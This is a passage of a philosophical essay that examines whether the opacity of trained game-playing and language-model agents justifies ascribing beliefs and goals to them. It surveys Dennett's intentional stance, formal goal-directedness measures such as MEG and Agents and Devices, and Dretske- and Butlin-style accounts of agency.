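Turing's program ran on the Manchester computer and used only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-digit number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. He was responding to the argument that humans can't be machines because no set of rules describes everything we do. He argued that failing to find the rules does not show there are none.

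The program is also a counterexample to the shorter argument. It is thoroughly opaque to anyone without the code, but it would be silly to say it believes something about the first number and therefore wants to reply with the second. Even if you said it wants to give exactly the reply it gives, you would only know what it wanted after seeing the reply. Defenders of the full argument can agree, because the second premise is false of this program.

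The same problem arises with parts of an agent's behaviour. OpenAI's developers could not explain why OpenAI Five dropped four wards on one spot, and the guess that it wanted to free its item slots did not let anyone predict when it would do so again. They could much more easily explain why the agent avoided Roshan, and a mental description works well for that behaviour, since the agent acted as if it believed Roshan would win. In these two examples, the mental description is less useful for the more opaque behaviour.

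### Thermostats and robots in a transparent world

Opacity may be unnecessary for attributing beliefs, as well as insufficient. McCarthy ascribes only three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat and that he chose the example partly to provoke. But he sees a modest benefit in ascribing them, because the same three beliefs describe thermostats that measure temperature in many different ways.

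A defender of the argument can answer that a thermostat's design explains its behaviour just as well, so we may use mental terms but don't need to. McCarthy's other example is harder to answer this way. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, in which a simple rule determines every cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. McCarthy imagines robots built out of these cells. They could know the complete physics of their world and its exact initial state, yet they could never predict one another by simulation, because a simulation run inside the world is slower than the world. He claims, without proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others.

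These robots have complete information about how their world works and lack only the time to use it. OpenAI's engineers can study a recorded game for as long as they like, but they lack a usable account of the agent's computation. Mental description is attractive in both situations, but for different reasons, and faster computers would help only the robots.

### Real patterns

This argument risks making beliefs look like a convenience for the observer. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replies that the success of the intentional stance depends on something objective. He argues that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

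His example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows evenly spaced black bars with nine dots wrong, the message can instead give a short rule for the bars and list the wrong dots. Ten bits are enough to locate each wrong dot, since 2¹⁰ (1,024) is more than 900, so the exceptions take 90 bits and the whole message is far shorter than 900 bits. If noise has randomised the whole picture, the rule saves nothing, and the bars are no longer a pattern in the data.

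Dennett then returns to the Game of Life. In principle, someone could build a computer out of on the order of 10¹³ of its cells and have it play chess against itself. Anyone could predict this machine perfectly by applying the rule to every cell. But an observer who realises that it is playing chess can predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. This shortcut works even though the machine is completely transparent, so Dennett's mature view does not need the premise that design-based prediction has failed.

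Some philosophers also argue that even an observer who knew only physics, and had no notion of belief, would come to reason in much the same way. Suppose this observer has recorded many chases in Dota 2. The enemy runs left in half of them and right in the rest, and after five seconds the agent's hero is beside the enemy in 90% of all chases. Even if every miss came in a leftward chase, the hero would still be beside the enemy in 80% of leftward chases. The observer can therefore estimate where the hero will be after three seconds by working backwards from its likely end point, since the hero must be close enough to get there in the remaining two seconds.

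Now the enemy runs left into the trees, out of sight, and doubles back to the right. The hero can't detect the turn, so it will do whatever it would have done if the enemy had kept running left. The observer should therefore predict that the hero will go left, even though it usually ends up beside the enemy and this time it won't. In this prediction, the usual outcome plays the role of a goal, and the imagined enemy still running left plays the role of a false belief. The observer might also have been able to calculate the hero's path from the network's weights, but working backwards from the usual outcome is easier. The argument explains why reasoning about beliefs and goals works for so many systems, but it leaves open whether the hero has a belief.

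Dennett's test for patterns is also easy to pass. He notes that a computer's "random" numbers come from a short program, so anyone who has that program can describe an endless series of them briefly. By the same reasoning, the replies of Turing's program form a real pattern. A short description supports attributing beliefs only if it is short because it mentions beliefs and desires. Later researchers have tried to quantify this.

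Several patterns can also be real at once. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the same data, one using a simple pattern that is often wrong and the other using a complicated pattern that is more accurate. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them is right. Someone who accepts this for trained agents can say that "wants the coin" and "goes right" are both real patterns in ordinary CoinRun levels. But then the fact that a pattern is real is no reason to say that the agent wants the coin rather than the right-hand end.

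### Beliefs that would vanish once we understood the network

*A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1948 report in which Turing says that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person may find an object intelligent while another does not, because the second has "found out the rules of its behaviour".

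Interpretability research creates a problem for the view that only opaque systems can have beliefs. Taufeeque and colleagues studied the weights of a Sokoban network and worked out much of how it builds its routes. If the network had intentions only while nobody could explain it, their research ended those intentions without changing the network. By the same reasoning, people would stop having beliefs once neuroscience could fully explain the brain.

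The problem does not arise for an as-if attribution. If we describe the network in mental terms only because we lack a better description, we can drop those terms once we have one. A realist needs a different response. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recounts Dennett's story of Martians so intelligent that they can predict us from physics alone and find us as simple as we find thermostats. Dennett answers that our beliefs still exist as patterns in our behaviour, and that Martians who never look for them are missing something.

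The Sokoban research suggests a better answer for trained agents. Understanding the Sokoban network strengthened the case for attributing plans to it, because the researchers found competing routes in its activations and could redirect the agent by editing them. If they had found a store of memorised moves, the case would have been weaker. While a network remains opaque, we don't know which of these results to expect, so its opacity is not evidence for either.

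### What a successful prediction leaves out

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, emphasises that the intentional stance commits us to very little. He repeats Dennett's example of a person, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally, designed to behave as she does. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's. Sally produces the same outputs as Ruth by a quite different method, and may differ from Mary in, for example, delays and errors. In everyday terms all three act alike, so attributing Mary's beliefs and desires is equally useful for predicting each of them. Dennett agrees that we therefore learn almost nothing about how a system works from a correct prediction.

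Stich objects to this instrumentalism, which treats beliefs as devices for calculating what someone will do. He also criticises Dennett's "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality". He finds Dennett's aims hard to reconcile, because Dennett wants to make everyday mental terms respectable by defining them through intentional systems, yet also says that beliefs as people ordinarily understand them do not exist. On Stich's charitable reading, Dennett replaces the everyday notions with tidier ones. Anyone who uses the argument from opacity to conclude that OpenAI Five has beliefs should then add that they mean the tidier notion, because listeners will probably assume they mean the everyday one.

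Stich sees that the position appeals to Dennett because it protects our view of ourselves as responsible agents. If having beliefs requires no particular inner design, no discovery about the brain can show that people have none. By the same reasoning, nothing researchers found in OpenAI Five's LSTM could count against its having beliefs, as long as its behaviour stayed predictable. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's attempt to find out from the hidden state whether the agent plans its attacks on towers.

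Dennett himself thinks theorists should move from the intentional stance to the design stance whenever they can. He says that anyone who describes something inside a system as a message or a command takes out a "loan of intelligence", and must then find a mechanism that does the same job without a reader or a commander. Dario Wünsch took out such a loan when he said that AlphaStar knew when to fight, and nobody has found the mechanism. Bridewell similarly argues that the words people used to describe AlphaGo, such as "discover" and "understand", mask how inadequate the explanation is.

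### When the agent plays better than we do

To predict a chess computer from the intentional stance, you have to work out its best move. Dennett acknowledges that this fails if the computer is better than you at finding that move. In 1971 the strongest human players could still beat every chess program, but today's best game-playing agents are stronger than any human. Lee Sedol had only the intentional stance to go on, and AlphaGo surprised him with a move that looked irrational to him.

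The intentional stance gives only rough predictions even when the predictor is as skilled as the agent. Dennett writes in *Real Patterns* that it can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves in chess, which leaves three or four out of 35. In the Dota 2 match against OG, a hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions, so ruling out the same share would leave between 800 and 8,000.

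A weaker player can still predict the outcome. Someone who predicted before OpenAI Five's public test that the agent would win every game would have been right 99.4% of the time. They only needed to know that the agent was strong. At most, they would have attributed to it a desire to win, but no beliefs about the position on the map.

Failed predictions are also hard to learn from. Dennett observes that when a person acts unexpectedly, we first suppose that they lacked information or had different priorities, and only later doubt their rationality. With a superhuman agent, we can also suppose that the move was right and that we don't see why. OpenAI's developers were in this position when their agent did not go for the melee barracks first. If observers can always explain a failed prediction in one of these ways, they are no longer testing whether the agent has the beliefs and desires they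 attribute to it.

You could ask another strong program for the best move and predict that the agent will play it. This might work well, but you would be using one opaque system to predict another, and you still could not say which beliefs led to the move.

### Unpredictability as a reason against belief

A different objection is that the unpredictability of systems trained by machine learning actually counts against attributing beliefs to them. If we say that someone knows how to drive, we expect a wide range of behaviour from them, such as stopping at red lights, giving way at junctions they have never seen and slowing down in fog. We are most confident that a person has such knowledge when nothing else could explain what they did. Systems trained by machine learning fail in ways that nobody expects, so there is nearly always another possible explanation for their successes.

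The argument from opacity starts from our inability to predict an agent from its design, whereas the objection concerns how we would expect the agent to act if it had the belief in question. We mostly cannot predict people from their design either, but they mostly act as we would expect given their beliefs. KataGo is also hard to predict from its design, but it did something that nobody would expect of a player who understood when a group is safe. The objection therefore challenges the premise that mental descriptions predict the agent well.

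Requiring that no other explanation be possible seems too strict, since we attribute beliefs to animals and small children on weaker grounds. It is more reasonable to narrow the attribution, which in KataGo's case means not attributing beliefs about rings. How far an attribution should extend then depends on tests in unusual situations, and an agent's opacity cannot replace them.

### Whether mental explanations are indispensable

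The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends the version of the argument in which mental explanations count as evidence. On List's account, a system with free will must be an agent that pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires, have more than one possible course of action, and have mental states that make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think it does. Dennett sometimes treats the success of the intentional stance as the definition of agency, but List treats it as an indicator, just as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. If we can explain a system well as an agent, that is evidence that it is one, especially if we can't do without this explanation. List compares this to our reasons for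 believing in gravity, which also rest on how well it explains things.

A system can be predictable and still meet the conditions. List's friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant, but he still chooses it. Thermostats and chess computers do not qualify, because we can explain them at least as simply without mentioning choices. A chess computer follows a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. But List adds that a system might be so complex that explanations without mental terms become "practically infeasible", and we could then describe it as we describe people.

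This last step relies heavily on what people happen to be able to do. OpenAI Five's policy is also a fixed rule, and if anything it has less to do with choice than the chess computer's rule. List concedes in a note that the chess rule may still contain the idea of a choice, because the rule is to pick the move with the highest score. OpenAI Five's weights specify its behaviour without reference to a score to maximise. The main reason for treating the two differently is that OpenAI Five's rule is too long and obscure for people to use.

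The comparison with gravity also works against arguing from infeasibility. Physicists accept gravity because it predicts many things precisely, and the difficulty of calculating an alternative would be a weaker reason to accept it. Nobody can predict a storm by following every molecule of air, but we don't attribute desires to the storm, because meteorologists can explain it by pressure and temperature. Trained agents also have descriptions that lie between single weights and beliefs. In Pong, for example, the description "it keeps its paddle level with the opponent's" predicted more than a sensible player's beliefs about the ball would have. Before anyone calls a mental explanation indispensable, they need to compare it with descriptions like this one as well as with the full list of weights.

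List's difference-making condition leads to a better test. A mental state causes an action in the required sense if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and would act that way in other similar circumstances with it. The Sokoban researchers came close to testing this when they edited the agent's planned route and the agent took the new one. But they could run that experiment only after finding where the network stores its plan, which made the network less opaque.

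## Measuring how far behaviour is explained by a goal

Several researchers have tried to measure how much it helps to treat a system as an agent. They work out what a goal-seeking system would probably do and what a simpler system would do, then calculate which description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about the same behaviour. A device follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent pursues a goal and makes a certain proportion of mistakes. Each hypothesis covers many possible systems, so the researchers average the probability of the observed behaviour over all the agents, which gives A, and over all the devices, which gives D. If both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

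P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

If a series of moves is nine times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis, the system has a 90% probability of being an agent.

The researchers tried this on a small grid with walls, four coloured balloons and a triangle that could move in four directions. The devices could react only to what was in front of them and to their own last move. The only goal an agent could have was to reach a particular balloon. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability each description assigns to the triangle's moves, so a lower number means a better description.

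| What the triangle does | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
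| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1 for the direct route and about 98,000 to 1 for the clumsy one. The clumsy route still counts as an agent's because that balloon was hard to reach. The score therefore measures how confident we can be that the triangle has one of the listed goals, but is a poor measure of how efficiently it pursues that goal.

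The random triangle's 92% probability of being a device is misleading, because the device hypothesis fits its moves only slightly better than the agent hypothesis does. Both fit worse than simply giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter, which yields a negative log-likelihood of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6.

The triangle that changed direction counts as an agent only because the researchers' definition lets agents switch goals along the way. Without this allowance, its score as an agent rises from 30.3 to 92.1, where higher means a worse fit, and the same moves count as a device's. The wall-following triangle might also have fit the agent description better if the list of goals had included "follow the walls".

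### The gain over random choice

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random. This measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), leaves out the device hypothesis.

In their main example, a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on one side. A utility function U expresses the goal by giving each outcome a number, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To allow for mistakes, the model of a goal-seeking mouse chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

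exp(β · U(a))

When β is 0, the model chooses at random, and when β is very large, it almost always chooses the better action. Of all the models that get the cheese equally often, this is the most random one, so it assumes as little as possible about the mouse apart from its goal. The researchers pick the β that best predicts the real mouse, then calculate

MEG = average of ln(model's probability for the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)

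Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best model does the same, with a β of about 1.1. Its average log-probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Random choice gives ln 0.5, or about −0.693, so the gain is about 0.37 nats per decision (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). If the mouse goes towards the cheese only 50% of the time, the best model also chooses at random and the gain is zero. At 80% the gain is 0.19, and at 100% it is 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

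These gains add up over a series of decisions. After 100 decisions at 0.37 nats each, the goal-seeking model assigns the mouse's choices about 10¹⁶ times the probability that random choice would. The maximum score per decision grows with the number of available actions. A Dota hero with 8,000 available actions could score up to 9 nats at every step, so we can't directly compare scores from different games.

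A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because a negative β predicts its choices equally well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they suggest that anyone who disagrees could add a minus sign to such scores.

If nobody knows the goal, a program can search for the utility function with the highest score. The researchers tested this in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where the wind sometimes pushes the agent towards a cliff. They took a policy that was optimal for the game's reward and made it choose its moves at random 10% of the time. The policy scored only 2.4 nats for that reward but 26.1 for another goal that the search found, so the highest-scoring goal was not the one used to build the policy. The game's reward probably scored low because the model assigns lower probability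 to mistakes that lose more reward, whereas this policy moved at random just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere.

Enlarging the target from one square to three made the game easier. The score for the game's reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, although the policy was optimal both times. More policies do well when the target is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal.

Simple devices can get the highest possible score. A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm scores 0.69 nats per decision for the goal of keeping the room comfortable, the same as a mouse that always finds the cheese. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case, because explaining its behaviour by a rule for when to heat is about as simple as explaining it by a goal for the temperature. MEG can't be used to compare these two explanations,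 since it compares the goal only with random choice.

### A goal for every deterministic system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, look for all the beliefs and goals that we could consistently attribute to a system. They represent the system's beliefs about its surroundings by an imagined environment, and its goal by a success signal that this environment sometimes sends out. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in the imagined environment. This environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, and the system may be unable to tell whether it has succeeded.

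By this definition, every system has at least one permissible attribution. If a system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history, we can even imagine an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one, because any other behaviour would make success permanently impossible. We could then say that a stone believes it must do exactly what it does in order to succeed.

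McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an attribution is rarely if ever useful, but their theory lacks a way to rank it below a sensible one, which they call a crucial missing component. They add that this is a problem for identifying agents by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues do, because being optimal for some goal does not set a system apart. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), notes that the earlier method assumes we already have well-defined classes of agents and non-agents.

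OpenAI Five samples its actions from a probability distribution, so there is no imagined environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one. If it always took its most probable action, there would be such an environment. This small change to the program has little to do with whether the agent has goals.

The theory is more informative about how beliefs and desires combine. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has already succeeded without noticing, and a 10% chance that it hasn't. The action needed to succeed from now on is different in each case. Since only one success counts, the system should act as if it hasn't yet succeeded. An observer who inferred its beliefs from this action alone would conclude that it was certain it hadn't succeeded, even though it had good reason to think this unlikely.

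### Tests on trained agents

MEG is hard to compute for large systems, so Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a cheaper measure. They consider two ways to produce a policy. One is to pick a reward function at random and find a policy that does well on it, and the other is to pick the policy itself at random. Their measure is

G = P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random choice)

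They can't calculate these probabilities directly, so they train a classifier on examples of both kinds. If the classifier gives a policy an 80% probability of having come from a reward, G is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

Xu and Rivera tried a version of this on agents trained by reinforcement learning to drive a simulated taxi. As a check, they changed the agents' action in 70 to 80 of the 500 possible situations so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the classifier's scores for the agents, but the scores stayed about the same. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifier had learned something else, such as how often a policy leaves the taxi where it is, and they call their results on these agents inconclusive.

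An agent may also score badly because it lacks ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for this by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

Suppose a language model has to build a tower from blocks. Random choices would earn 10 points, the model's separately measured skills would allow 50, and it earns 40. Its score is 0.75, because it gained 30 of the 40 points that its skills could add to the random result. A model that is bad at measuring blocks doesn't get a lower score for that, because the score is relative to its own skills. But the measure only works for a task that someone has set, so it can't reveal a goal that nobody gave the model.

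In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's mistakes might make sense given what it believes. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a fully visible grid. The model made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference.

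When the researchers added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. The model behaved like the agent that collected more keys than it could use, except that the researchers had given this model its goal in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

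They then used probes to decode the model's map of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that inaccurate maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the mistakes. But a mistaken move can also be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance, particularly on an open grid, where two of the four moves are often optimal. Comparing the decoded maps with maps that contain the same number of random errors would show how much of the 57.9% is due to chance.

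The evidence that the model acts on this map is also weak. Editing one layer at the positions where the probes had read the map did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers edited all layers at once and at other positions in the text.

### The choice of goals and situations

All these measures depend on which goals the researchers consider. If a goal can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG score, since its goal could be to act exactly as it does. If the researchers leave out the goal an agent pursues, the agent can score close to zero. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that uses an agent's path to infer its desires, beliefs and goals, but chooses only from sets that the researchers defined beforehand. The program also assumes that the agent takes a fairly short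 path to its goal. It will therefore attribute a belief to any moving system, including one that has no beliefs.

Even with a sensible list of candidate goals, several can score highly. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent gets the coin only by reaching the right-hand end, so it scores at least as high for a goal about its position as for one about the coin, even if the coin is its actual goal.

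The score also depends on which situations are tested. For the CoinRun agent, the goal of reaching the coin would score high on ordinary levels and much lower on levels where the coin has moved. In *Towards Responsible AI*, researchers compared driving programs that approached a pedestrian. One was designed to be reckless and another to be cautious, but they behaved too similarly in the original situation to be told apart with any confidence. Testing them in one altered situation was enough to distinguish them.

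Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that more tests would settle what an agent wants. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we can always divide a goal more finely. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and that it isn't objective. But many of these distinctions don't matter for a given purpose. Someone setting a mousetrap, for example, only needs to know that the mouse will go for the cheese in it.

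They also object that MEG treats everything around the agent as an environment that doesn't react to its strategy. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may walk away from it as a bluff, so the calculation has to include what each expects the other to do. Bluffs are possible in Dota 2 and StarCraft II too. The problem is smaller if researchers test an agent against an opponent whose weights are frozen, because they can then treat the opponent as part of the environment.

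Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency depends on prior choices, which they call a reference frame. These include where the agent ends and its environment begins, and what counts as a meaningful goal. For OpenAI Five, we would have to decide whether the hand-written rules that buy items belong to the agent. If they do, a goal has to explain the agent's purchases too.

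A measurement can be relative in this way without being arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet everyone who uses the same frame gets the same speed. But physicists can convert speeds exactly from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically, so researchers who choose different frames have no agreed way to compare their scores.

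### Whether the score depends on what the observer knows

The formula for MEG doesn't include how well anyone understands the system. To calculate it, researchers need to know how the system acts and be able to try other policies in the same environment, but they don't need to know how it works inside. The Sokoban network's score didn't change when researchers worked out how it builds its routes. The thermostat gets the maximum score although its design is completely transparent. By this measure, an agent's opacity doesn't support the claim that it has a goal.

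Opacity matters only if we compare the goal-based model with something other than random choice. Random choice is the best prediction for someone who knows nothing about the mouse. Someone who has watched it long enough knows that it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time and can already predict its choices as well as the goal-seeking model does. For this observer, the gain is −0.325 − (−0.325), or zero. Similarly, OpenAI can calculate the exact probabilities of OpenAI Five's actions from its weights, and no goal-based model could predict those actions better on average. A spectator could still predict the same agent much better by considering its goals.

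Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power. Their example is the network that suggests AlphaGo's moves. Describing it as a device would take a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. This is close to the argument from opacity. But, as with Dennett's chess computer, the short description helps only someone who can work out which moves win. Ignoring the computation this requires gives the agent hypothesis an unfair advantage, so the researchers suggest handicapping it in one version of their method.

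The agent hypothesis can gain only a limited advantage over the device hypothesis if the observer has unlimited computing power and counts every possible program as a device. Some of these programs take a goal and compute how to achieve it, so they behave just like agents. If the shortest planning program is c bits long, the agent hypothesis can be at most about 2ᶜ times as probable as the device hypothesis, however long the observer watches. An observer with less computing power can't run all these programs, so the advantage may become much larger.

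A score for how well a goal explains an agent's behaviour can compare the goal with random choice or with the best other description that a particular observer can use. Opacity makes no difference to the first comparison, which therefore cannot support the argument from opacity. Opacity can raise the score in the second, but the score then partly measures the observer's limits. A high score of this second kind gives that observer good reason to describe the agent in terms of goals, but poor reason to conclude that the agent has goals regardless of who describes it, because the score could fall to zero once the observer gets the weights and a faster computer.

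A better comparison would use the same set of simple devices for every observer, as in the balloon experiments. A high score would then mean that no rule in the set predicts the behaviour as well as a goal does, and this would not depend on what anyone knows about the system. But the score would not show what produces the behaviour. In the balloon experiments, the experimenter could make the triangle follow any series of moves, so the triangle could get a high score as an agent without containing anything that represented a balloon.

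## What an agent would need in order to have beliefs, desires and intentions

Many philosophers would deny that a triangle following scripted moves wants a balloon, however well that goal predicts its path. They think beliefs and desires depend on what happens inside a system, or on how it came to behave as it does. If they are right, we cannot conclude that an agent has beliefs just because its network is hard to understand. We would first have to find out what the network does, or how it learned to do it.

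### How learning gives an internal state a job

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out and revises a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that action is behaviour governed by thought. Take a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Whenever a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. The bird pecks at various things, finds that the red pellets taste good, and learning connects the visual state to pecking. For Dretske, a piece of behaviour counts as an action under three conditions:

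1. The system has internal states that correlate with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in such a state.
3. This learning happens partly because the state correlates with that feature.

Through this learning, the visual state acquires the function of indicating red pellets. Because it has this function and does not merely correlate with the pellets, it can be wrong. If a red bead puts the bird in the same state, the bird pecks at something inedible and, on Dretske's theory, has a false belief.

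Dennett objected that it is unclear why the connection has to come from learning instead of evolution or design. A simple answer is that otherwise thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, would count as agents. Butlin admits that a full defence of the requirement would need more, but accepts it for the sake of argument.

DeepMind found a neuron in the Capture the Flag agent that becomes active when a teammate is holding a flag, which satisfies the first condition. For the other two, researchers would need evidence that the neuron affects how the agent plays, and that training strengthened this effect because of what the neuron tracks. They could suppress the neuron in versions of the agent from different stages of training and compare how they play.

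Dretske's theory gives a less definite answer when two features occur together in training. In Pong, the opponent's paddle was nearly always level with the ball, so an internal state that tracked one also tracked the other. The state might represent the ball, because returning the ball brought reward, or the paddle, because the paddle triggered the state. Understanding every weight in the network would not be enough to settle this, because the answer depends on which correlation mattered during training.

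Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible. He argued that intelligence has to come from learning and that nothing artificial does. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske's own earlier book mentions learning in neural networks. OpenAI Five is artificial, but it learned nearly everything it does.

### Why reinforcement learners count as agents

Butlin mainly objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, a program shows it an image, compares its answer with the correct label and adjusts its weights. The activity that pictures of pandas produce in the network comes to cause the answer "panda" because that activity correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, even though it pursues no goal.

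AlexNet's classification of one image has no effect on which image comes next, so it never selects an output for what that output makes possible later. A game-playing agent has to learn to select actions this way, because its actions determine which rewards it can reach later. Butlin therefore defines an agent as something that selects outputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. Such a process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it serves to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

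One example is DQN, which reached human level on Atari games. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each action, the training algorithm shifts this estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. Suppose that opening a door brings no reward but leads to a room where the agent has learned to collect 10 points. With γ at 0.9 and an initial estimate of 0, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9. As the estimate rises, the agent comes to prefer the door to an action that earns 2 points and leads nowhere.

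A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not an agent by Butlin's test, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next. A program that plans with a model its programmer supplied also fails, because it has learned nothing. The hand-coded chess computer that Dennett used to introduce the intentional stance fails for the same reason.

OpenAI Five counts as an agent on Butlin's account. Its weights no longer changed when it played OG, but Butlin holds that an agent remains one after training stops, because its behaviour still results from the right kind of learning. A network that learned only to copy OpenAI Five's moves would not be an agent, even if it copied them all correctly. Decision trees that researchers fit to trained agents would not be agents either. On this account, AlphaStar was at first only an imitator of human players and gradually became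 an agent during reinforcement learning.

Butlin argues that two systems with identical behaviour can differ in this way because instrumental value shaped the original's learning directly, but explains the copy's behaviour only indirectly, through the examples it learned from. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of a human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, write that a physical double of a creature would have all the same abilities. They agree that practice matters for how abilities normally arise, and argue that reinforcement learners can acquire abilities of this kind while logic-based programs cannot. But they stress that living creatures' abilities fade without practice, unlike a frozen network's.

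On Butlin's view, anyone who knows how OpenAI trained its system can tell that the system is an agent, even if they don't understand its network. This conclusion is modest, since Butlin says that having a "goal" in this sense is not the same as a person having a goal in mind.

### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that search forward through a model of their environment can act for reasons, which is a more demanding kind of agency. Philosophers distinguish reasons that actually count in favour of an action from motivating reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* defines as those that count in its favour "in the agent's eyes".

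In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung summarises Butlin's argument that a model-based agent acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals. It does so because it represents which situations its actions lead to and how valuable those situations are, and chooses accordingly. R-Max, an early algorithm, does this explicitly. It keeps one table of what to expect after each action and another of the reward in each situation, then adds up the expected rewards for every sequence of actions a fixed number of steps ahead.

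AlphaZero also qualifies, since it learned to evaluate positions and uses those evaluations in its search. If it rejects a move because the search found a reply that captures its stones, the expected capture is its reason, and an engineer can find that reason in the search record.

OpenAI Five has no built-in search. Suppose one of its heroes retreats from a tower. Training may have made retreating more likely because staying was dangerous, without the agent representing what would happen if the hero stayed. The hidden state decoders predicted whether a hero would soon die given how the agent was actually going to play, so they don't show that the agent represents what would happen if it acted differently. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of alternative actions as the essential property of agency. By that standard, it is unknown whether OpenAI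 Five is an agent.

The Sokoban network was also built without a model or search, but it learned to form routes for its boxes, and researchers changed its moves by editing those routes. Butlin's argument depends on whether the network represents the consequences of its actions and chooses on that basis, not on whether a programmer wrote the search. The Sokoban network does this at least in part, since it represents where a box will go and drops many routes that run into obstacles. However, the researchers found no representation of how much reward each route would bring. The network is a reasonable candidate for acting for reasons in a limited sense, which nobody could have known from its design or opacity.

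### Plans without commitment

An agent that has a plan may still not have an intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts deliberation about how to do it. Someone who intends to visit a friend stops weighing other ways to spend the evening and looks up train times.

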